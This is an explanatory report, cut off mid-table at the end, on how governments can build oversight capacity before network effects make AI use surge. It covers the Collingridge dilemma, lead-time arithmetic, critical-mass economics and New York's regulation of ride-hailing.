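# Building oversight capacity before network effects cause a surge in AI use

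## Why the timing of oversight matters

Some products spread slowly for years and then very fast. Ride-hailing apps did this in many cities during the 2010s, and AI chatbots have done it since late 2022. The number of users can multiply within weeks, while governments usually need a year or more to pass a law. An agency needs months to get a budget and hire staff, and more months before the staff have useful data and know how to test the product. If use grows faster than that, the product can harm many people before the government can measure the harm or has the power to act.

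One common cause of sudden growth is a network effect, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, isn't much use to someone whose friends aren't on it. Once enough people use the product, a point economists call critical mass, adoption grows by itself.

A surge is a rise in AI use that happens faster than an agency can normally respond. Growth that overwhelms a city office with two analysts may be manageable for a national regulator that already receives monthly figures from every operator. Oversight capacity is the legal authority, data, staff, money and technical means to notice harm and act on it, and lead time is the time needed to build each part of it. Lead times vary considerably. An office can publish a reporting form in weeks, but a law requiring companies to fill it in may take years.

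Surges can also happen without network effects. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week and that uptake has been faster than that of the personal computer. Many of those people may have started because the product was free and useful to them, regardless of who else was using it. An agency that takes a long time to prepare has the same problem either way, though the cause affects how early it could have foreseen the growth.

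### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people can still control a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites a more often repeated version: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is apparent, change is expensive and difficult.

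In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson explains why a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become clearer. He writes that a young technology keeps changing, and its effects only become evident once companies deploy it widely and people adjust their behaviour around it. That same process creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and they resist control. A network effect makes both problems worse. Growth that takes months instead of years leaves less time to observe the product while few people depend on it. Once people use it to reach one another, each of them also loses something when others leave, so late limits harm even users they do not directly restrict.

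Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, managing entrenchment (the process by which a technology becomes hard to remove) and making experts less dogmatic. It is easier, for example, to change course with many small production units than with a few very large ones. Network effects tend to work against this flexibility, because people benefit from using the same product as others.

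People often mention the "pacing problem" alongside the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem concerns speed, whereas the Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge and power. A legislature could be too slow to prevent a harm it knew was coming, and passing laws faster would not help if it did not know what to put in them.

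Most experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a multi-round survey on European AI policy, expected AI to develop faster over the next decade than governments can regulate it. One respondent objected that the lag is an old argument and "not universally true", since regulation sets values that new technologies have to conform to. The survey collected expectations and did not measure how late regulators have actually been.

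The historical record is more encouraging than the theory. Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that control usually did catch up. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Growth in scale even helped, because it became easier to persuade people that the problem deserved attention. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, a small number of competent operators built redundant safety measures into equipment and routines.

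Parson qualifies this good news in two ways. Catching up late only counts as success if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. The successes also mostly involved harms whose mechanism scientists already understood, or facilities that were few and easy to monitor. Regulators did worse where the harm depended on how people chose to use a general capability, and where the technology was hard to define, as Parson says artificial intelligence is. On this evidence, a late response to a new kind of vehicle has a better chance of working, a fair one, than a late response to a general-purpose AI system.

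### The lead-time calculation

How early an agency has to start depends on how fast use is growing. If growth is roughly exponential, meaning that use doubles at regular intervals, a short formula gives the time available:

time to reach a given scale = doubling time × log2(target use / present use)

The number of doublings between present use and target use is the base-2 logarithm of target use divided by present use. Growing from 100,000 users to 10 million is a hundredfold increase, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That is about 93 days if use doubles every two weeks, or 3.3 years if it doubles every six months.

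| Doubling time | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 47 days | 93 days | 140 days |
| One month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| Three months | 10 months | 20 months | 2.5 years |
| Six months | 20 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| One year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |

An agency then compares the interval with the time it needs to prepare each part of its oversight. Suppose it needs a year to hire and train a testing team. If use doubles every six months, the agency can start when use reaches 100,000 and still finish more than two years before use reaches 10 million. If use doubles every two weeks, the team has to be ready, or nearly ready, before use reaches 100,000.

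The formula also works in reverse and gives the level of use at which work has to begin:

starting level = target use / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose an agency needs nine months to hire analysts and then six months to negotiate access to company data. If a product's user base doubles every three months, it will double five times in those fifteen months, growing 32-fold. To be ready when the product reaches 10 million users, the agency must start when it has about 312,000 and may look too small to bother with. Doing both tasks at the same time would cut the lead time to nine months, so the agency could wait until the product had 1.25 million users.

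If an agency misjudges the important scale by a factor of two, its estimate of when use will reach that scale is off by one doubling time. The same error in the doubling time makes the whole interval wrong by a factor of two, so a hundredfold rise expected in 186 days could arrive in 93. Old data make this worse, because use that doubles every two weeks grows about 90-fold between quarterly reports.

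The calculation also needs a rule for when capacity exists, since governments often announce measures long before they can carry them out. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots that run on AI models, offers a usable one. Liu defines governance lag as the delay and mismatch between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. The response must change an enforceable duty, open a formal review, activate a funded programme or deliver material help. A public statement or a preliminary consultation does not end the lag. Liu also asks what share of deployments the reporting covers, because an agency can react quickly to everything it sees and still miss most deployments.

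The number of people using a product cannot keep doubling forever, so the formula fails as the market fills up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. That leaves roughly one and a half billion users, a number that could double only two or three more times before it included everyone alive. Exposure, the amount of use against which an agency counts incidents, can keep growing after that, because one person can hold more conversations or run many AI agents at once. For a product that already has many users, the calculation should therefore use conversations, trips or agent hours instead of people.

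### Building capacity and imposing restrictions

A government can build oversight capacity without restricting companies, or restrict them without building capacity, but people arguing about whether to regulate early often treat the two as one activity. Building capacity means obtaining data, hiring staff, setting up channels for reports of harm and learning to test products. Restricting companies means limiting what they may sell or do, for example with a ban, a cap on numbers or a condition that a product must meet before release.

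The Collingridge dilemma applies mainly to restrictions. A legislator choosing a good restriction has to know which harm is coming and what would prevent it, while an agency needs to know much less to count trips or conversations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Building capacity early eases that dilemma because it mainly produces evidence. The Singapore Consensus recommends that policymakers seek more transparency from leading AI developers and set up reporting infrastructure that generates evidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on a combination of documentation, evaluation standards, reporting duties and reviews.

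However, building oversight capacity involves reporting, which takes up companies' time, and a company may refuse to hand over data unless a law requires it. An agency must also make some guess about future harms when it decides what to count.

North Carolina is an example of building oversight capacity without restricting AI use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of the state's AI governance, found that measures to make government use of AI visible took effect before any legislation did. One participant had expected little from the legislature and instead favored an executive order, a leadership council and "accelerators" inside the departments. Another said that the people carrying out the plans were overwhelmed and that the state had paced some commitments accordingly. The study relies on accounts from people involved in one state, and it acknowledges that such governance could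 be read as partly symbolic. Even so, the interviews suggest that building capacity takes time even without restrictions.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for AI systems classed as high-risk were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those duties depended on national authorities to enforce them, independent bodies to assess products, and technical standards for companies to follow. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports delays in all three. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi, who heads the assessment companies' trade association, says that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that the system "cannot fully function" until those authorities exist.

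The EU responded by postponing the duties. Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the final act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council of the EU's statement on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. These dates are 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force, and use that doubles every six months grows about a hundredfold in 40 months.

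Missing institutions were probably not the only reason for the delay. Niestadt notes that several business representatives asked for a later date, some industry groups wanted an even later one, and campaign groups and citizens contested the need for any change. But the shortage of authorities and standards gave supporters of a delay a practical argument that opponents could not easily answer. If the member states had built that capacity on time, the dispute would have been about the merits of the rules.

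### Ride-hailing as a precedent

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber used software to match passengers with drivers and set prices, while people drove the cars. This is not AI in today's sense, but the case is useful because the companies grew faster than the agencies responsible for overseeing them could keep up, in many cities and under different laws, and researchers have had years to study what followed.

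*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title phrase for businesses whose plans depend largely on getting the law changed, such as Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports company DraftKings. The tactics it documents include working in legal grey areas, mobilising users for political support and growing "too big to ban". Timing is central to the last tactic, and Pollman and Barry's summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes companies that try to reach that size before regulators can act.

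This business strategy exploits the control half of the Collingridge dilemma. For Parson, the ability to control a risk depends on political support as well as legal authority, administration and technical skill. A company that gains a million satisfied customers before the first hearing has changed the politics of regulating it, whatever the law allows. Pollman and Barry think such companies could make political participation easier and improve policymaking, but they see a danger where a company's interests diverge from the public's. Their article describes tactics and the conditions that favour them, including ample funding and a product with mass appeal. It does not measure how often size alone saved a company from a ban.

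*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, follows the conflict over Uber through American cities, state legislatures and courts. It finds that platform companies disrupt both a sector and the way it is regulated, and that the politics of Uber did not fit existing models of regulation. An agency preparing for a surge in AI use therefore cannot assume that it will still be in charge when the surge arrives.

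Ride-hailing is a weaker precedent for the knowledge half of the dilemma. Cities had licensed taxis for generations and already understood crashes, insurance, fares and drivers' pay, but many lacked clear authority over the new companies and data about their trips. Ride-hailing is therefore good evidence about what happens when a regulator knows roughly what to worry about but is still late. It is much weaker evidence about products whose harms are unfamiliar, as some harms from AI agents are likely to be.

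## How network effects make slow growth turn sudden

Economists use the idea of critical mass to explain sudden growth in products with network effects. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, published the standard model in 1974 while studying how a telephone company could start a video calling service, which would be worthless to its first customer. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, argues that the model suits online services better than much of the research that followed. Later economists mostly studied long-lasting purchases, such as the choice between two kinds of video recorder, whereas people can easily join or leave a website and use several at once.

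### The critical-mass model

Suppose a share n of the population uses a communication service. Each person values membership at v × n, where v measures how much that person cares about reaching others. Values of v are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Joining requires p, which can include effort as well as money. A person with a v of 0.5 would accept a p of up to 0.1 if 20% of people used the service, and up to 0.4 if 80% did.

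A person joins if v × n is at least p, which means that v must be at least p/n. Because v varies evenly from 0 to 1, the share of people who meet that condition is:

share who want to use the service = 1 − p/n

If n is smaller than p, even the keenest person won't pay, and the share is zero.

A network sustains itself when the share of people who want to use it equals the share who already do, so that n = 1 − p/n. Rearranging gives n² − n + p = 0, which has two solutions:

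n = (1 ± √(1 − 4p)) / 2

At a price of 0.16, the square root is 0.6 and the solutions are 20% and 80%. An empty network also sustains itself, because nobody wants to join a service that nobody uses.

To see which of these outcomes would last, suppose that people decide in repeated rounds whether to use the network, based on its current size.

| Round | Start at 21% | Start at 20.1% | Start at 19% |
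|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 21.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 25.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 68.8% | 38.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 57.9% | 0 |
| 6 | 79.1% | 72.3% | 0 |

A network that starts with 21% of people grows towards 80%. One that starts at 19% falls to 15.8%, and then everyone leaves, because even the keenest person values membership at only 0.158, which is less than the price. The critical mass is therefore 20%. It is unstable because each round multiplies a small gap from 20% by about four. The multiplier is p/n², where p is the price and n is the share of people in the network. Near 80% it is about a quarter, so the network returns to 80% after a small disturbance.

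The network that starts at 20.1% grows slowly and then suddenly, although the product and the price stay the same. It gains 0.3 percentage points in the first round and about 20 points in the fifth. The lead-time formula fails here because it assumes that use doubles at regular intervals. An agency using first-round growth would calculate that use would take about 47 rounds to double, but it doubles in fewer than five.

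The model gives no dates, because Rohlfs assumed only that people act after some finite delay, so a round could last a week or a year. Locating the critical mass also requires knowing how much each person in the population values the service, and Schmalensee calls it "extremely unrealistic" to assume that anyone knows this.

### How price moves the critical mass

A lower price reduces the share of the population that a company has to attract before growth sustains itself.

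| Price | Critical mass | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.25 | None | No network survives |

At a price just above 0.25, the service fails even though almost three quarters of the population would pay that much if everyone belonged. The rest would leave, making the service less useful, so the least keen of the remaining users would leave too, and so on until nobody was left.

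A price cut can start a surge by itself. Suppose 12% of the population uses a service that costs 0.16. Use is shrinking because the critical mass at that price is 20%. If the company cuts the price to 0.09, the critical mass falls to 10% and the network begins to grow towards 90%. Ten Kate and Niels explain in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) that companies subsidise a launch to lower the critical mass to the platform's current size.

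Rohlfs suggested giving the service free to a carefully chosen group for a limited time, or starting with a low price and raising it as the network grows. In the worked example, a network that includes a share n of the population keeps growing as long as the price is below n(1 − n). A company that has reached 80% of the population at a price of 0.16 could raise the price to 0.24 and keep 60%, but a new network charging 0.24 would first have to attract 40%. Above 0.25, the company would lose everyone. A fee or burdensome rule that a regulator introduces late would act like a price rise in this model, so a large network might lose some or all of its users.

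Some products grow slowly for a long time until a small drop in price makes them take off. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, analyses a product that is partly useful on its own and gets cheaper over time. The keenest people buy it first, and each price cut adds a few more. Eventually the price falls so low that the network can't stay small, and adoption jumps to a much higher level, even if the last price cut was no bigger than the earlier ones. Cabral shows that this jump is more likely when the product's value depends heavily on other users and when potential users are similar to one another. In practice, people react to past user numbers, so the jump takes time and adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

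Rohlfs doubted that people care only about the total number of users, since most communicate mainly with a few contacts. If each person joins when three of their five main contacts have joined, a network can stay empty or stay full, and it may also last with only some small groups using it. A company can then build up one group at a time, as Facebook did by launching at one university after another. For ride-hailing, the relevant group is the riders and drivers in one city. National figures can therefore look modest even when use has already taken off in some places.

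### Platforms with two sides

Many platforms connect two groups, such as riders and drivers, and depend on cross-side network effects between them. Ten Kate and Niels measure the strength of a cross-side effect as the percentage change in one group's demand when the other group grows by 1%. They show that a critical mass exists only if the product of the two effects is greater than 1.

Suppose that 10% more drivers attract 15% more riders, an effect of 1.5, and that 10% more riders attract 8% more drivers, an effect of 0.8. The product is 1.2, so a 10% increase in drivers leads to a further increase in drivers of about 12%, and each round of growth is larger than the last. If the effect of riders on drivers were only 0.6, the product would be 0.9. The original 10% would lead to another 9%, then about 8%, and the growth would fade. Growth can therefore sustain itself even when one effect is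 below 1, as long as the product is above 1.

A two-sided market has no critical mass if growth in either group discourages the other. Ten Kate and Niels give the example of media funded by advertising, where a larger audience attracts advertisers but more advertisements put the audience off. Such a business can still grow quickly, but the two groups do not keep driving each other's growth.

Economists disagree about how to define the critical mass of a two-sided platform. *Failure to Launch* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2010) defines it as a frontier, the line of group-size combinations that separates growth from collapse. Evans describes it more informally, in PYMNTS's *Ignition Strategies*, as a range of minimum numbers of customers in each group. Ten Kate and Niels prefer a single pair of sizes, the unstable point from which a small increase leads to growth and a small decrease to collapse.

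Whether a platform grows or collapses can depend on which group reacts first. Suppose that riders and drivers each follow the earlier demand formula, with a price of 0.16 and the other group's size in place of n. The single-point definition gives a critical mass of 20% of both potential riders and potential drivers. Now suppose the platform has 30% of the riders but only 15% of the drivers. If drivers react first, their share rises to 47%, which brings the riders to 66%, and the platform grows towards 80% on both sides. If riders react first, they find too few drivers to justify the price and all leave, and then the drivers leave too.

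Whether a lopsided platform takes off can therefore depend on which group reacts faster. Ten Kate and Niels accept that the frontier is a correct concept, but point out that drawing it requires knowing how fast each group reacts, which the demand model does not include. They add that a company usually learns only how people respond near its current size and price, so it does not know how far away its critical mass is. An agency with less data than the company is unlikely to know either.

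### Evidence from telex, fax and a new platform

Cabral and Leite (1992) looked for a critical mass in Portugal's telex network, which businesses used to send typed messages between terminals. They used annual data on subscribers, fees and the waiting list from 1962 to 1987, stopping there because fax machines changed the market in 1988. They estimated the critical mass at about 20% of the number of adopters in 1987, whereas the 20% in the worked example is a share of the whole potential population. They also estimated that a 10% increase in network size would lead to 0.7% more subscribers in the short run and 15.9% more in the long run.

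The long-run figure is fragile because the initial regression gave a result that did not allow Cabral and Leite to calculate long-run growth, so they fixed one coefficient at a range of plausible values and estimated the rest. They also listed other possible causes of the sharp rise in the late 1970s, including the aftermath of the 1974 revolution, better terminals and growing foreign trade. When they tested trade, it had a significant effect on demand. The critical mass is also an estimate, since nobody observed the network reaching it.

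The American fax market had a clearer surge. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, report that the average price of a machine fell from more than $2,000 in the early 1980s to about $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987. Annual demand more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. They attribute the surge more to the growing number of machines than to price, partly because the steepest price falls came before 1987. But buyers may also have waited for prices to stop falling, as the paper's model implies. The estimates rest on about 15 annual observations and imply that each new user added more value than the last, which Economides and Himmelberg find troubling.

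They also use "critical mass" to mean the smallest network that can exist at any price. In the worked example, that would be 50%, whatever the company charged. Because the term has more than one meaning, figures from different studies are not always comparable.

Expectations can matter as much as current numbers, because people may join a small network if they expect it to grow. *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations* (Boudreau, 2021) describes a field experiment that tested this. An American university was launching a platform where students and alumni could work with companies on internet-connected products. Over 60 business days, the platform invited 16,349 people with degrees in engineering, computing or science, and about 5% joined. Some invitations, chosen at random, included forecasts of the number of companies and of 2,500, 10,000 or 25,000 users by the end of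 the year. Some also gave the current number of users.

Boudreau found that including any forecast of user numbers reduced the share of people who joined by about one percentage point on average. A forecast of 2,500 users led fewer people to join than no forecast did. Higher forecasts attracted more people than low ones, but not significantly more than no forecast. Forecasts stopped having a significant effect once the platform could report at least 1,000 current users. Mentioning more companies made people less likely to join, perhaps because they expected companies' projects to divide users into smaller groups.

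The 2,500-user result is harder to interpret because that forecast always appeared with the lowest company forecast. Boudreau's estimates imply that about 4.3% of people who saw this combination joined, compared with 5.1% of people who saw no forecast and 5.9% of people who saw the same company forecast with 10,000 expected users. The experiment is good evidence that a company's statements about its future can change individual decisions. It cannot show whether they change a platform's chances of success, since everyone was deciding about the same platform, and people may trust a university more than a start-up.

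Boudreau also notes that most platform ventures never take off, so the histories of products that reached critical mass make a surge look more predictable than it was. MySpace had an early lead in social networking, but Schmalensee describes how Facebook almost completely replaced it, since users could easily switch or belong to both. An agency that prepares only for the current leader may be preparing for the wrong company, so data on the whole type of product are safer to rely on.

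### Other causes of sudden growth

Without a network effect, a product can still spread quickly because the company improves it, cuts its price, advertises heavily or installs it by default on devices people already own. People may also copy one another. As with a network effect, each adopter then leads to more, but the product does not become more useful as more people use it. A person might buy a kitchen gadget after seeing a neighbour's, but it would work equally well if the neighbour threw theirs away.

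| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Network effect | People use the product more when the people they deal with join, and less when those people leave |
| Better or cheaper product | Use rises soon after the change, including among people with no contacts who use it |
| Advertising | Use rises where and when the company advertises, and growth slows after the campaign |
| Default installation | The number of installations jumps, while active use may rise much less |
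| Imitation | People join after others do, but get no more out of the product as it spreads |

These causes also work together. In the worked example, the cut from 0.16 to 0.09 started the growth and the network effect raised use from 12% to 90%, so neither alone explains the whole increase. Default installation could also start this kind of growth by putting a product above its critical mass on the day of release, if people actually used it.

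### How researchers tell the causes apart

The shape of the growth curve is the most readily available evidence. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) compares three kinds of model. In contagion models, people adopt a product after contact with someone who already has. In social influence models, they adopt once enough others have, and in social learning models, once they have seen enough evidence that the product worked for others. Young shows that each kind leaves a characteristic "footprint" on the curve, even when people differ from one another.

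Other researchers are less confident about how much a curve can reveal. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, find that a typical adoption curve is consistent either with people learning from one another or with differences in when each person is ready to adopt, and that researchers need more information to judge how much each contributes. Cabral likewise argues that an S-shaped curve cannot confirm any particular theory, because it can arise without network effects. Forecasting tools that fit such curves, including the Bass model, have the same limitation. The two positions are compatible because detailed data may show differences that aren't visible in a general S-shape. But a company that changes its price or advertising partway through will change the curve too.

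Cabral proposes looking at average use per adopter instead. If the most interested people adopt first and there are no network effects, the average falls as less interested people join. If the product's value comes from other users, each person's use also grows with the network, which pushes the average up.

| How the product spreads | Average use without network effects | Average use with strong network effects |
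|---|---|---|
| The keenest people adopt first | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| People adopt as they hear about it | Stays constant | Rises |

Cabral tried this test on American fax machines and found that the number of pages per machine rose and then fell, as the model with strong network effects and different kinds of adopters predicts. But the data series was short, and as machines got cheaper, fewer people may have shared each one. Use per person could then have kept rising while use per machine fell, which would fit word of mouth combined with network effects. The test is also weaker for products that companies update often, because improvements, like network effects, can increase use by existing users.

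Software prices also provide evidence of network effects. Shy (2010), in *A Short Survey of Network Economics*, summarises research showing that buyers paid significantly more for spreadsheet programs compatible with Lotus, then the popular standard. This premium is fairly direct evidence, because compatibility is valuable mainly to people who want to work with what others use. Shy also cites a finding that a 1% increase in a software package's number of users was associated with a 0.75% higher price. This is weaker evidence, since a better package would attract more users and sell for more anyway.

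Comparing groups of people to find network effects runs into what the economist Charles Manski calls the reflection problem. The name comes from the difficulty of telling whether a person or their mirror image causes the movement when the two move together. Manski (2006) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that people in the same group often behave alike. They may influence one another, or they may have similar needs and circumstances. If almost everyone in an office uses the same chatbot, each person may find it more useful because colleagues use it, or the employer may have bought it for everyone.

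In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), Manski shows that researchers cannot infer group influence from behaviour unless they already know which group each person responds to. Even with that knowledge, they may not be able to. For example, if researchers group people by occupation, and occupation also determines how useful the product is to each person, they cannot separate the influence of colleagues from the usefulness of the product. If the grouping is unrelated to usefulness, every group behaves the same on average, so there are no differences to compare. Inference is most likely to work when the grouping and usefulness are moderately related.

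Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. A company could offer a product to randomly chosen people and measure whether their friends, who received no offer, became more likely to join. To separate a network effect from imitation, it would also need to measure whether existing users benefited more from the product when their friends joined. Agencies can rarely run such experiments themselves, but a company that has run them could share the results.

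## Ride-hailing: more drivers, shorter waits and unequal data

Ride-hailing has a cross-side network effect that riders can see in their wait times. When more drivers are free nearby, cars arrive sooner, which attracts more riders and gives drivers more work. Economists have measured parts of this loop using the companies' trip records. Public agencies had uneven access to such records. New York City's regulator collected them from the companies it licensed, while San Francisco's officials had to estimate the number of trips from what the apps displayed.

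### How the density loop works

The app sends each rider a free car, so pickups are quick when many free cars are nearby. Each extra car helps less than the one before. In Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl's *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017), the simplest case is a flat city where cars drive in straight lines at a constant speed. Average pickup time is then proportional to 1/√(free cars), so halving it takes four times as many free cars.

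Every working driver is either free, on the way to a passenger or carrying one. That gives a formula for the number of trips a fleet can complete:

trips per minute = (working drivers − free drivers) / (trip time + pickup time)

Suppose that 1,000 drivers are working, that a trip takes 15 minutes, and that pickups take 10 minutes when 100 cars are free.

| Average pickup time | Drivers free | Driving to a passenger | Carrying a passenger | Trips per hour |
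|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 15% | 45% | 1,800 |
| 8 minutes | 16% | 29% | 55% | 2,200 |
| 15 minutes | 4% | 48% | 48% | 1,910 |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 66% | 33% | 1,320 |

The fleet completes the most trips when pickups take about 8 minutes. When pickups take longer than that, almost every driver is busy, but the fleet serves fewer people because drivers spend so long reaching them. Castillo and colleagues call this a "wild goose chase". Drivers who complete fewer trips earn less, so some stop working, which leaves even fewer free cars and makes pickups longer. A platform that has grown well past its critical mass can therefore still break down on a busy evening. Street-hailed taxis avoid the problem because their drivers don't have to drive to distant passengers.

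Size protects a platform from this. If the fleet with 5-minute pickups doubled both its drivers and its trips, pickup time would fall to 3 minutes 20 seconds, and each driver would be as busy as before.

Castillo and colleagues looked for wild goose chases in Uber's Manhattan trips from December 2016 to February 2017. When spare capacity fell below a threshold they had calculated from traffic and matching data, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved customers rose steeply. Knoepfle, a coauthor, worked for Uber, and the paper defends surge pricing, Uber's practice of charging more when demand is high. Still, the paper made a specific prediction about where the breakdown would start, and the data could have contradicted it.

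### How large a platform has to be

Drivers choose where to work, and the loop draws them to places that are already busy. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (Ghili and Kumar, 2020) models drivers who want to minimise the time they spend waiting for requests and driving to passengers. Competition for requests spreads drivers out, while long pickup drives push them towards dense areas. The second force is stronger on a small platform, so its drivers cluster in the centre and riders elsewhere struggle to get a car.

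Nobody records the trips that people wanted but could not get, so Ghili and Kumar used the imbalance between rides into and out of an area as a proxy. Most people who travel into a neighbourhood leave it soon afterwards. If a company takes 100 riders into Staten Island for every 60 it takes out, while a rival takes out nearly as many as it brings in, the first company probably has too few cars there. In ride records for Uber, Lyft and Via in New York, they found that the imbalance was greater in less dense boroughs and greater still for smaller platforms.

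Ghili and Kumar estimated that a platform needed about 3.5 million rides a month in New York before its size stopped distorting where drivers worked. In a later version of the paper (2021), they give a range of 3.29 to 3.64 million and note that Lyft reached about that size in mid-2018. They also used records from Ride Austin, a non-profit service in Texas, to confirm that drivers respond to pickup times.

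This threshold differs from critical mass, because a platform below 3.5 million rides can survive and grow but serves the city unevenly. Above that size, the network effect from extra density adds little to coverage. The estimate also implies that a regulation that shrank Lyft or Via would probably have harmed the outer boroughs more than the centre. Ghili and Kumar did not estimate whether the city as a whole would have been better or worse off.

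### Fares and shared drivers

Price changes offer another way to observe the loop. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed UberX, the company's standard service, in 36 American cities from June 2014 to January 2017. A 10% increase in the base fare shortened waits by about 6%. Drivers worked more hours and riders took fewer trips, so the share of working time drivers spent with passengers fell by about 7% and more cars were free. Within about eight weeks, drivers' hourly earnings were close to their original level.

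The result supports one link in the loop, that more available cars shorten waits. It also suggests a limit to the next link, from shorter waits to more riders, because the shorter waits did not win back all the riders put off by the higher fare. Uber's base fares mostly fell over the period, with sharp cuts in many cities in January 2015 and January 2016. Cheaper rides, as well as the network effect, may therefore explain much of the growth in those years. Two of the three authors were Uber employees and shareholders, though the company had no right to review the paper.

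The data also provide slight evidence of a density effect. Waits fell substantially by early 2015 and then stayed about level, while drivers became much busier. A larger platform can shorten waits and keep drivers busier at the same time, as in the worked example, but better matching software could too.

The loop is weaker for any one company when drivers and riders use several apps. A driver with both Uber and Lyft open shortens waits on both, so Lyft gains from drivers whom Uber attracted. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026), a review by a University of Alabama economist who is not the Uber co-author, argues that this habit and the ease with which riders switch apps make it harder for a platform to exploit its network effects. Using several apps doesn't give a city the same relief, because a car that switches between two apps is still on the road. For an agency worried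 about traffic or drivers' pay, the combined size of all the companies matters more than the size of the largest.

### New York: trip data before legal authority

When Uber started in New York City in 2011, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission already licensed taxis and for-hire vehicles, which passengers book in advance. Uber and Lyft cars are for-hire vehicles. The commission began requiring trip records from for-hire companies only under a rule it adopted in 2014, and in January 2015 it suspended Uber dispatch bases that had not submitted theirs. It still had no power to limit the number of cars.

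The number of for-hire vehicles in New York City rose from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to more than 120,000 in 2019, according to the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation in *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). Average weekday speeds in Midtown Manhattan fell from 6.1 to 4.3 miles per hour between November 2010 and November 2018, though the two agencies did not blame ride-hailing alone. They concluded that the companies had flooded the market with cars to keep waits short and stimulate demand. As a result, drivers spent more than 40% of their working time unpaid and without a passenger.

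The two agencies describe vehicle numbers as stable until 2013, so most of the tripling took about five years, or a doubling roughly every three. That is slow compared with the growth of many apps. A city with the power to act could have kept up, but the City Council did not give the commission that power until August 2018, when it passed several laws at once. Local Law 147 stopped the commission from issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, ordered a study and, for the first time, let the commission limit their number. Local Law 150 dealt with drivers' pay, after the commission had found that more than 96% of app drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage.

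The New York City Council's *Local Law 149* (2018) created a separate licence for large companies. It covers any service that dispatches 10,000 or more trips in the city in one day, and it counts all the dispatch bases that share a brand together, so a company cannot stay below the line by splitting itself up. To get the two-year licence, a company has to provide:

- a business plan with forecasts of its trips and vehicles, and an analysis of its effect on traffic, transit and noise if the commission requires one
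- the place, time, distance, fare and driver's pay for every trip
- the time each vehicle spends connected to the app, carrying passengers, driving to them and waiting between trips

Operating without the licence carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. The threshold is low compared with the size at which density stops mattering, since 3.5 million rides a month is about 115,000 a day. The law therefore applies to a company while its network effects are still growing, which other scale triggers do not always do.

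Even so, the commission took more than a year to put the licence into practice. Heinzen (2019) told the council in September 2019, in *Testimony of William Heinzen, Acting Commissioner*, that four companies had crossed the threshold: Uber, Lyft, Via and Juno. The commission had set the fee at $380,000 and received their applications, but had not yet decided on any. The new category was already useful because it let the commission write rules for large companies alone, including the minimum pay rules that took effect in February 2019.

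| Date | What happened in New York |
|---|---|
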